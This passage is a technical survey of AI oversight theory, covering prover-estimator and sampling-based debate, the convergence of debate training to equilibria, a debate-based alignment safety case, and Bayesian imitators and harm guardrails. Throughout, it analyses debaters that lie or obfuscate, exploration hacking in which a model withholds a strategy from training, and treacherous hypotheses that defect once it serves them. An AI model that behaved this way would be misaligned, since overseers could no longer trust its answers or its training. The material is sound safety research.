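3. Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims.
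4. A random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out whether it makes the current claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability, times ρ^(−k), where k is the level. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
5. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it carries over, k falls by one, and the debate returns to the second step.
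6. At level 0, the human judge's verdict replaces the draw, and Alice again earns or loses the difference from Bob's probability.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. In the last round, Alice must also supply the relevant piece of evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so that she can't make up a different proof for each branch.

### Stability and its corrected definition

A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the claim has probability at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

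Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it. If 66 support it, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 support it, a single mistake reverses the majority, so ρ is 50. When a proof needs all q of its steps, ρ equals q.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, and the revision corrects this. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that in the first version, Bob estimated each subclaim given the truth of the earlier ones. In a comment on their post, Barnes took the stability condition to mean that a claim's error must be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. No decomposition that matters can meet such a condition for every pattern of correlations. If some combination of mistakes reverses the conclusion, Bob can give that combination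 probability ε, which makes the conclusion wrong with probability ε too. The revised definition covers all joint distributions and allows the error to grow by a factor of ρ.

Correlations between errors matter even for simple rules. Suppose a rule takes the majority vote of three true subclaims, and Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. But Bob can instead give each of the three pairs a 5 percent chance of being false together. Each subclaim is still false 10 percent of the time, but the majority is wrong 15 percent of the time, so ρ is 1.5.

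### Why an honest prover wins

The completeness theorem guarantees that an honest Alice can earn at least ρ^(−(d+1)) on average, however much computing power Bob has. It assumes that her decomposition is ρ-stable and that she can answer every subclaim correctly.

The majority vote among three true subclaims is an example of this with one level (d = 1) and ρ = 1.5. If Bob dishonestly gives the main claim a probability of only 0.4, he can either tell the truth about the subclaims or keep up the lie by giving each pair a 20 percent chance of being false together.

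| Bob's strategy | Opening reward | Consistency check | Judge's verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Lies, then tells the truth | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Lies consistently | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

By lying, Bob saves 0.27 at the start but loses 0.40 later. Stability keeps him from shrinking an error by more than a factor of ρ per level down, and the rewards grow by a factor of ρ per level to compensate. With a less stable decomposition, he could spread a large lie so thinly over many subclaims that exposing it would earn Alice less than he had saved.

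### Why obfuscation earns nothing

Suppose Alice claims that ten subclaims are all true, but one is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the check. If she picks a subclaim and says that Bob's 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, which averages to zero. She could gain on average only by knowing more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

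The soundness theorem extends this to every strategy Alice could use, including unstable arguments. For each one there is a strategy for Bob, not much more expensive to compute than hers, that keeps her average reward to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is as small as one likes at the price of a larger Bob. Wrong answers therefore earn almost nothing.

Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the equilibrium has to be Stackelberg, in which Alice commits first and Bob responds. If Alice's decompositions meet the completeness conditions on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, she answers a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at every such equilibrium, even if each player is only approximately optimal. Because Alice commits first, the proof also doesn't need the minimax theorem. Alice's class can be any set of functions, including a nonconvex set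 of deep networks.

### The convex step in the soundness proof

Convexity enters the proof where Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's probabilities. Let h(x) be Bob's distribution over the 2^q combinations for input x, and g(x) the distribution that puts all its weight on the true combination. Bob needs an h that Alice can't tell from g. More precisely, every test f that she can compute must have nearly the same average on true answers as on answers drawn from h:

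|average of f under g − average of f under h| < δ.

The construction starts with equal probabilities for all combinations. If some test shows a gap of at least δ, it shifts h in the direction that closes the gap and projects the result back onto the set of probability distributions. It repeats this until no test shows such a gap.

This is online gradient descent, in which the loss may change from step to step. Here the loss is the gap that the current test reveals. It is convex because it is the absolute value of a linear function of h plus a constant, and the set of possible h is convex too. A standard theorem then bounds the regret, which is the average loss over T steps minus that of the best single choice in hindsight, by a quantity of order √(2^q/T). The truth g is one of the available choices and has zero loss on every test, while every step the construction takes has a loss of at least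 δ. The construction must therefore stop within order 2^q/δ² steps.

The projection argument from earlier gives the same bound more directly. With a step size of δ/2^q, each shift lowers the squared distance between h and g by at least δ²/2^q. Projection doesn't increase this distance, because the set of distributions is convex and contains g. The squared distance starts below 1, so there are fewer than 2^q/δ² steps, which is 400 for q = 2 and δ = 0.1.

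The proof relies on both convexity and realizability, but it represents Bob as a table of probabilities, for which both properties hold automatically, whatever the shape of a network's loss. The construction proves only that a small circuit for Bob exists. Nobody can carry it out, because each step needs the true answers.

### How large the estimator must be

Each step of the construction evaluates a test on all 2^q combinations, and Bob has to output a probability for each of them. Tests take longer to compute for longer inputs and more subclaims, and δ has to be about η/(2d + 1), since errors add up over the levels. For inputs of n bits, the result is a circuit of size

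O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

which can query Alice's strategy at any gate.

The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for q = 2 and 163,840 for q = 5, which is 1,280 times as large. But a wider tree needs fewer levels. Reaching about a million basic questions takes 20 levels with q = 2 and 9 with q = 5, which reduces the ratio to about 260.

Width can also make arguments more stable. η must be smaller than Alice's honest reward of ρ^(−(d+1)) to be useful, so the circuit size grows like ρ^(2(d+1)). If each claim needs both of its two subclaims, ρ is 2. If it needs only a majority of five subclaims, and all five are true, ρ is 5/3. Leaving out only n and constants, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for the tree with two subclaims per claim and 4 × 10¹¹ for the tree with five. Using five subclaims therefore lowers the bound substantially when they make the argument redundant, but raises it substantially otherwise.

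Even the better figure is far above the two million or so basic questions in the wide tree. Bob's computation is easier to obtain than human judgement, but at this size the theorem doesn't guarantee less total work than checking everything. It does so only for much deeper debates, because each level multiplies the bound by about 2.8 and the number of basic questions by 5. The bound may also be pessimistic, and a trained estimator might need far less work.

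### Which assumptions protect against false answers

Soundness is the safety guarantee, since it stops Alice from profiting by false answers. Completeness makes the protocol useful by ensuring that honest answers earn a reward. They rely on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Needed for completeness | Needed for soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Some prover in Alice's class can answer every subclaim in its own decomposition | Yes | No |
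| That decomposition is stable | Yes | No |
| Bob's class contains the circuits that query Alice's strategy | No | Yes |
| The judge is right about the basic questions | Yes | Yes |

If one of the first two fails, honest answers may earn too little, and some questions go unanswered. Developers can detect this from low rewards, as long as Bob responds well. If Bob's class is too small, or training doesn't find the right member of it, Alice may earn high rewards for false answers, and developers lose this warning. In the discussion of his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving says that Bob must know what Alice knows, for instance because they are similar models and Bob can see her reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to steer arguments in ways that Bob can't defend against.

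The requirement on Alice is also demanding. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a guarantee of 95 percent correct answers means ε = 0.01. Alice's class must then contain a prover that can answer all its own subclaims on all but one in 25,600 questions, and her decompositions can be unstable on no more than that same fraction. A model can know an answer without being able to do this. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often trust a conclusion because of experience and intuition, which they can't easily turn into steps a layperson could check.

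Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest creating stability by voting over many pieces of evidence for each claim. Because a hundred studies with the same hidden mistake are no better than one, safety then depends on assuming that the evidence is independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

In her comments, Barnes praises the formal result but doesn't think it solves the original problem. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject some honest arguments too. The stability condition also excludes honest arguments in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that formal proof checkers could handle mathematical claims that need such arguments, leaving debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

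### Replacing the estimator with a sampling rule

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same stable problems without a trained estimator. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ for her argument and wins at once if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

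Bob uses a linear program to set the probability of picking each subclaim. He gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of mistakes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he minimizes the sum of the weights. The minimum is ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims form such a set, so picking a subclaim in proportion to its weight finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d).

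The minimax theorem applies again here, in a small game that meets its conditions. Alice chooses where to put her mistakes, Bob chooses which subclaim to examine, and both can randomize over a finite list. Bob doesn't have to estimate whether any subclaim is true or know what Alice knows, so the guarantee no longer needs an assumption about his class of networks. It also holds for each question separately instead of on average, and Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both players. Alice still has to find a stable argument and answer its subclaims correctly.

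With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, a false answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 147 times therefore catches it with at least 90 percent probability. Each debate needs one human judgement, so this takes 147 judgements, compared with 970,299 for the whole tree. The bound for prover-estimator debate is useless here, because 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁸⁹.

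Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only as a black box that answers questions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the basic questions are all different, a checker that is right 90 percent of the time needs at least 0.8ρ^d judgements, or 52 in this example. Barnes and Christiano had suspected such a limit when they concluded that one can trust a large argument only if random checking would probably find its flaws.

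## Whether training networks to debate reaches the equilibrium

Li and colleagues can write down Bob's strategy in advance, but most debate protocols rely on training to produce both debaters. The theorems about those protocols describe equilibria. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, count a protocol as successful if Alice answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium of its game. Training only adjusts the two networks' weights in small steps, moving each network in the direction that currently raises its own reward. This process can fail to reach the equilibrium even when the game is convex.

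### A convex game where gradient steps fail

Take the debate in which Alice hides a flaw in one of two steps and Bob has time to check only one. Let Alice put the flaw in the first step with probability (1 + x)/2, and let Bob check that step with probability (1 + y)/2, where x and y lie between −1 and 1. Bob then finds the flaw with probability (1 + xy)/2, so Alice wants to lower

f(x, y) = xy

and Bob wants to raise it. The payoff is linear in each player's choice, which makes it convex-concave: convex for the player who minimizes it and concave for the player who maximizes it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both toss a coin.

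When both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and ends each circle 37 percent further away, until it reaches the limits at ±1. If Bob instead waits for Alice's update before making his own, the circles stop growing, but the pair still never converges.

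Averaging over time helps. Let each player move any value beyond ±1 back to the limit, and use a step size of 2/√T for T steps. The standard regret bound for online gradient descent then says that each player's total result is within 2√T of what the best fixed choice would have earned. Adding the two bounds gives

|average x| + |average y| ≤ 4/√T,

which is 0.04 after 10,000 steps, even though the strategies themselves keep circling.

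Optimistic updates, which also damp the cycling in safety training, make the strategies themselves converge. Each player follows twice the current gradient minus the previous one. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5 percent per step, and after 1,000 steps it is 0.6 percent of its initial value. *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games* (Kadan and Fu, 2020) extends earlier results on this kind of last-iterate convergence from two players to networks of many players.

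### What an averaged debater would be

In the averaged solution, Bob tosses a coin, but a copy of Bob saved at any one moment may check the first step nearly every time. As with safety constraints, the average is a collection of saved copies, so an averaged Alice could be honest in most debates while some of her copies lie in nearly all of theirs.

One could look for a single set of weights whose outputs equal the average of the outputs seen during training. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023) define their averaged solution this way in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, and point out that it cannot be computed efficiently for general networks. Training a new network to imitate the mixture is more practical, but it works only if the new network's class contains something close to that mixture.

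### Hardness without convexity

If the payoff is not convex-concave, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose Alice chooses x and Bob chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and Alice wants (x − y)² to be small while Bob wants it to be large. If their numbers differ, Alice would rather match Bob's, and if they match, Bob would rather move away, so one of them always wants to change their choice.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, therefore ask for less. In an approximate local equilibrium, neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ. For a payoff whose slope is at most G and whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the difficulty depends on δ:

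- If δ is below ε/G, every point qualifies, because nobody can gain that much so close by.
- If δ is below √(2ε/L), such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. (The hardness proof covers δ from √(ε/L) upwards.)
- If δ is comparable to the size of the whole strategy set, such a point may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard, even when ε is a constant.

With G = L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the two thresholds are 0.01 and about 0.14. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, including finding Nash equilibria in general games. A polynomial-time algorithm for approximate local equilibria would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time.

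A second theorem needs no assumption about complexity classes. An algorithm that can only query the payoff's value and gradient at chosen points needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, L, G and the number of dimensions. Finding an approximate local minimum of a function with values between −B and B takes only about BL/ε queries, because each useful step lowers the loss, which can't fall below −B. When two players compete, Bob's step can undo Alice's, so there may be no quantity that measures their joint progress.

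These proofs restrict the players' choices jointly, roughly by forcing x and y to stay close together, whereas debaters' weights can vary independently. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that if such joint constraints differ between the two players, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear payoff like xy, which is easy when each player has a separate convex set. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) shows that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even without joint constraints, when every coordinate can vary independently between 0 and 1.

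The hardness results cover worst-case smooth payoffs, which a debate's payoff may not resemble. They also concern local equilibria, while the debate theorems need global ones. The Stackelberg form used in prover-estimator debate avoids the problem that an equilibrium may not exist. If Alice commits first in the (x − y)² example, she can choose x = 1/2 and lose at most 1/4. But to evaluate each possible commitment, training has to find Bob's best response to it.

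### Games that are convex in the networks' outputs

A game has hidden convexity if its payoff is convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. If each player in the hidden-flaw game sets a probability through a logit, σ(θ) for Alice and σ(φ) for Bob, the payoff is S-shaped in θ and in φ, so it is not convex-concave in them. It is still the product xy of the two outputs, which is convex-concave.

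Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove that gradient training reaches an equilibrium of the hidden game, and not merely a local one, under four conditions:

- The hidden payoff is strictly convex in one player's outputs or strictly concave in the other's.
- Each output has its own separate set of weights.
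- From the starting weights, each output can reach its equilibrium value without first getting stuck at a flat point.
- The steps are infinitely small.

The hidden-flaw game violates the first condition because its payoff is linear in both outputs. With infinitely small training steps, the quantity 1/(1 − x²) + 1/(1 − y²) never changes, so the players circle the equilibrium forever. If both start with a 75 percent chance of choosing the first step, then whenever Bob's chance passes through 50 percent, Alice's is 82 or 18 percent.

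Adding a penalty on large outputs, (λ/2)x² − (λ/2)y², makes the payoff strictly convex-concave and turns the circles into inward spirals. The equilibrium of this game stays at the coin toss. The penalty can move the equilibrium of other games, but only slightly if λ is small and the original equilibrium is well-behaved. A larger λ speeds up convergence but can distort the equilibrium more.

Sakos and colleagues note that requiring separate weights excludes even the usual softmax formula for choosing among several options, since every logit affects every probability. They remove this condition by multiplying the gradient by a matrix that accounts for how the outputs respond to the weights, so that to first order the outputs move as if the players had adjusted them directly. The method requires that changes in the weights can move the outputs in any direction, with a response that is neither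 arbitrarily small nor arbitrarily large. If the hidden game is strongly convex-concave, the squared distance of the last iterate from equilibrium falls like 1/t after t steps with noisy gradients, and geometrically with exact gradients.

Sakos and colleagues compared their method with plain gradient descent on small networks. In a regularized version of Matching Pennies, which has the same structure as the hidden-flaw game, both methods reached the equilibrium, but plain gradient descent was slower and more erratic. In a game where 30 players each decide whether to visit a crowded bar, only their method reached the equilibrium. Each player adjusted only five numbers.

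Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, keep ordinary gradients and rely on wide networks instead. They name debates between language models as one motivation. The players, which take turns updating, are networks with one hidden layer and random starting weights. The payoff combines a strongly convex term for each player with a bilinear term that connects them. If the networks are wide enough, their outputs can initially move in every direction, and the weights move so little during training that this stays true. In the region where it holds, every point where both gradients vanish is a global equilibrium, and training converges to one exponentially fast with high probability.

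The required width grows like n³/d for n training examples with d inputs each, ignoring logarithms and other factors. For 10,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, that is a billion hidden units per player. In comparable results for training a single network, the required width grows only in proportion to n. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also assume that an equilibrium exists. For image generators, this corresponds to being able to match the data distribution exactly, so the result still relies on a form of realizability in addition to convexity in the outputs.

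### Best responses from an oracle

Another approach treats the debaters as black boxes and requires only that each can find a good reply to the other's past moves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, study repeated games with N possible actions, where N may be the number of possible responses. Listing every action is then infeasible, so they assume an oracle that returns the best action against the opponent's past play.

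An exact oracle is not enough. Suppose Bob always checks whichever of two steps has contained more flaws so far. An Alice who knows his rule can put the flaw in the other step every time, so Bob never finds it, although always checking the same step would have found it at least half the time for one of the two steps. Chen and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, without further structure, an efficient algorithm with an exact oracle can have regret on the order of √N.

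A smooth oracle adds a random bonus to every action's past score before picking the highest. Alice can no longer predict Bob's choice exactly, and his expected regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T log N). With N = 2^1000 possible responses, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes roughly 70,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Adding the two players' regrets, as in the game xy, shows that their average strategies approach an equilibrium of a zero-sum game if both keep their regret low. Chen and colleagues' main new algorithm also controls a stricter kind of regret, which matters in games that are not zero-sum.

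This result does not depend on the networks' shape, because the players' randomized strategies form a convex set and the payoff is linear in them. But it requires an oracle that searches every possible response, which ignores the difficulty of training. The random bonus must also be defined for all N responses. The guarantee applies to average play, not to the last debater. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of adding noise to language-model debates and report that both helped in some scenarios.

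### Whether language-model debaters meet the conditions

Debates have hidden convexity if the players' outputs are chosen correctly. The probability of a transcript is the product of Alice's probabilities for her statements and Bob's probabilities for his. If each player's outputs are the products of that player's own probabilities, with one product for each possible transcript, then the average payoff is linear in each player's outputs, and each player's possible outputs form a convex set. The payoff is not convex-concave in the probabilities of individual tokens, because those are multiplied together.

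Since the payoff is only linear, convergence needs a penalty. The KL penalty that developers already use is strictly convex in the response probabilities, so it could serve this purpose in a debate where each debater makes one statement. But the penalty would have to be very small. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256, or about 0.004. A penalty that changed payoffs by 0.01 could outweigh that reward, while a much smaller one would slow convergence. Training would also have to get very close to the equilibrium for the reward to make a difference.

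A language model can't meet the requirement that outputs can move in any direction, because it can't move them in more independent directions than it has weights, and it has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. It can't be a tabular policy for the same reason. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's theorem requires this freedom only on the training inputs, which is more plausible. By a simple count, a model with a trillion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 could control the next-token probabilities separately in up to 20 million contexts. But the theorem assumes fixed inputs and one hidden layer, and debaters face new contexts whenever their opponent changes.

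Unlike the convexity condition, the realizability condition cannot be repaired, at least in the form these theorems use. A weaker version may be enough in practice, since most of the responses the condition covers are nonsense that neither debater would write.

### Cycles between honesty and lying

Irving and colleagues saw the problem of convergence when they proposed debate. They hoped that gradient descent could find approximate equilibria, as self-play had produced very strong players of Go and chess, but knew of no theory that explained why it should. They describe a possible cycle:

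1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and along the way learn to point out flaws.
2. Once both are honest, they forget how to expose lies.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

The second stage is plausible because skill at exposing lies earns no reward when there are no lies. The gradient then does nothing to preserve the skill, and updates for other purposes can erode it. Training against a pool of earlier opponents may help, since some of them still lie. Irving and colleagues point out that the first version of AlphaGo used such a pool and later versions did not, and that a pool does not guarantee stability.

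### Convergence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with prover-estimator debate in mind. One of its four main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better with any other policy. They divide it into three parts:

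| Claim | Evidence they ask for or offer |
|---|---|
| An efficient pair of models at such an equilibrium exists | A mathematical proof |
| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look reasonable |
| The local equilibrium is approximately global | Evidence that training can find the global one, and that the models have not held back |

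The third claim has the weakest support. Buhl and colleagues note that one can compute equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games in linear time, but they call this weak evidence because debate between networks is not tabular. Even if training can find the equilibrium in principle, it may take too long, for instance because a model would need enormous arguments to justify what it knows by intuition.

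They consider the main danger to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training does not reinforce it. Bob might never use a counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about, and training would then settle at a point that looks stable. They say it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main danger, and they leave the space for supporting evidence blank. An ordinary local optimum could also stop training early, and they have no good evidence against that either.

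Their remedy would be an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models have not missed much available reward. Nobody knew how to provide a robust one when they wrote. They suggest, among other things, freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her with adversarial reinforcement learning. If Alice's reward falls a lot, the pair was not at an equilibrium. If it doesn't, that is only moderate evidence that the pair was at one, because Bob may still have missed the same strategies as before.

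In the sketch, the company also keeps training the agent while using it, to stop its behaviour from drifting. A guarantee about average play would not be enough for this, because the company always uses the latest version of the agent. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument as a whole "is not strong with current techniques."

### Experiments on judges and on equilibria

Irving and colleagues came close to measuring play at an equilibrium in their first experiment, but they did not train the debaters. A neural network judge saw only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit. An honest player and a liar, who both saw the whole image, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Both chose by tree search, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge.

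| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest player's wins if the liar must commit to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

This is good evidence that strong play in this small game favours honesty, especially when the liar has to commit. It isn't evidence about gradient training, because the players used search instead.

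For language models, the evidence is mostly about judges' accuracy. Buhl and colleagues cite Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), who trained language models to win debates through self-play and found that this made judges more accurate. They take this and two other studies as evidence that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks. The benefit had not yet carried over to settings where the judge has nearly the same information. The length of a debate may matter too. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which single-turn debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, and another in which debates of unlimited length did, compared with consulting a single adviser who was right half the time.

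Better judging does not show that training reached an equilibrium. In the hidden-flaw game, suppose Alice puts the flaw in the first step 82 percent of the time and Bob checks each step equally often. Bob finds the flaw half the time, as he would at the equilibrium, but a newly trained Bob could find it 82 percent of the time by always checking the first step. Win rates between the current debaters don't show this weakness in Alice's strategy. Reaching an equilibrium wouldn't be enough to help judges either, because a judge with a systematic bias may reward both debaters for exploiting it.

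In the small games that Sakos and colleagues used, the equilibrium is known, so one can measure how far training is from it, but there is no judge and no question of truth. For language models, one would have to estimate that distance by training new opponents against frozen debaters in both roles and adding up how much the new opponents gain. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still listed as an open question whether debate training reliably reaches an equilibrium. They noted that most experiments had used a single reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates with little recursion, which leaves the deep, branching arguments in the theorems largely untested.

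## Bayesian guarantees: when the true hypothesis is missing from the prior

Bayesian oversight needs only one learner, whereas debate needs two networks to reach an equilibrium. The learner keeps many hypotheses about the world or about a person and becomes cautious when plausible ones disagree. A prior gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The results form the posterior. The theorems assume that the learner computes posteriors exactly, so they need neither a convex class nor successful training. They do need realizability, which here means that the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero.

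### The log-prior bound

A Bayesian learner predicts with the average of its hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. For a whole sequence of observations x, this average gives a probability ξ(x), which is the sum over hypotheses of prior times probability of x. No term in the sum is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x),

where μ is the true hypothesis and w is its prior. Taking logarithms gives

log [μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ log(1/w).

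The left side, averaged over sequences drawn from μ, is the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions over the whole sequence. This divergence is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual predictions, so the total error stays below log(1/w) however long the sequence is.

If the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, the expected total KL divergence between the true probabilities and the Bayesian predictions is at most 13.8 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a predicted probability can be off by 0.1 or more only if that prediction's KL divergence is at least 0.02. On average this happens at most about 690 times, even over an unlimited number of predictions. A prior of one in a trillion only doubles this bound.

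The logarithm comes from averaging the hypotheses' predictions. Suppose there are a million equally probable hypotheses, and each false one makes a single wrong prediction, no two at the same step. The total log loss of the averaged prediction is then exactly log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. A learner that always follows one of the most probable hypotheses could at each step happen to pick the one about to fail, and would then make nearly a million mistakes.

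### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use a Bayesian learner to imitate a person, the demonstrator, in an environment that never resets, where a single mistake could be permanent. The imitator has a countable set of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it.
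2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives.
3. It acts with these probabilities, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If two kept hypotheses assign two actions probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help the remaining 10 percent of the time.

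The theorems assume that the demonstrator's policy is in the set, with a prior w greater than α. They conclude that

- with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never drops the true policy from the hypotheses it keeps;
- the imitator asks less and less often, because the expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities is at most Aα⁻³(24/w + 12), where A is the number of actions;
- as long as the imitator keeps the true policy, events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, provided that the environment reacts in the same way whoever chose the action.

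Unlikely events remain unlikely because, if the true policy is among those kept, the lowest probability that any kept policy gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own. When the imitator asks with probability θ, an action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator, so an action that the demonstrator would never take remains impossible. For events that are merely unlikely, these factors multiply over time, and the proved bound is weak. Over a fixed period, it shrinks roughly like 1/log³(1/p), where p is the event's probability under the demonstrator.

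Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses, including the true one, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. The theorem guarantees far less, since its limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the hypotheses start out equally probable.

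Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think a good approximation would plausibly be enough, but they don't prove it.

### How many questions

Cohen also presented the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model with goals of its own, which predicts well until a false prediction would serve those goals. A learner that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree could catch such a model at that point.

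The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the number of questions could grow like 1/w. If a different bad hypothesis disagrees at each important decision, the imitator has to ask every time, and each answer may eliminate only one hypothesis. He thought w, the true demonstrator's prior probability, was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen agreed about the worst case but expected most wrong hypotheses to fail early, when each observation would eliminate a large fraction of them. The number of questions would then depend mainly on how probable treacherous hypotheses are relative to the correct one.

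The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for hypotheses that make definite predictions. Suppose the harmful hypotheses have a total prior of at most ε and the true one has a prior of at least δ. The learner asks a yes-or-no question only if some hypotheses predict each answer and the total weights of the two groups are within ε of each other. It then needs about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

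Christiano considered it quite possible that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the number of questions impossibly large. Cohen thought the honest hypothesis was probably simpler, since a treacherous hypothesis must compute the honest prediction and also when to depart from it. Christiano answered that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, as when a short program generates a long one and runs it. The theorem needs only a positive prior on the true hypothesis, but the number of questions is workable only if the true hypothesis is reasonably probable compared with the harmful ones.

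### Bounding the probability of harm

A guardrail is a check that blocks an action if it looks too dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail could bound the true probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

If observations are independent draws from the true theory, and this theory has a positive prior and belongs to a countable set of distinct theories, the posterior converges to the truth. After some finite number of observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's. The theorem does not specify how many observations this takes.

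Their other main theorem does not assume independence. It uses the imitator's rule for keeping theories, with α < δw, where w is the true theory's prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability never exceeds the highest harm probability that any kept theory assigns.

The proof tracks 1/(posterior of the true theory). When the data come from the true theory, this quantity never rises on average. It starts at 1/w, where w is the true theory's prior probability, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. Otherwise the posterior stays above δw, and so above α, and the true theory is always among those kept. The highest harm probability among the kept theories is therefore at least the true one. If w is zero, 1/w is undefined and the proof doesn't apply.

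For example, suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.1, 2 and 50 percent respectively. The weighted average is 0.77 percent, so a guardrail that blocks actions only when this average exceeds 1 percent would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses the 50 percent figure and blocks it. This is right if the least probable theory is true, but may be needlessly strict otherwise.

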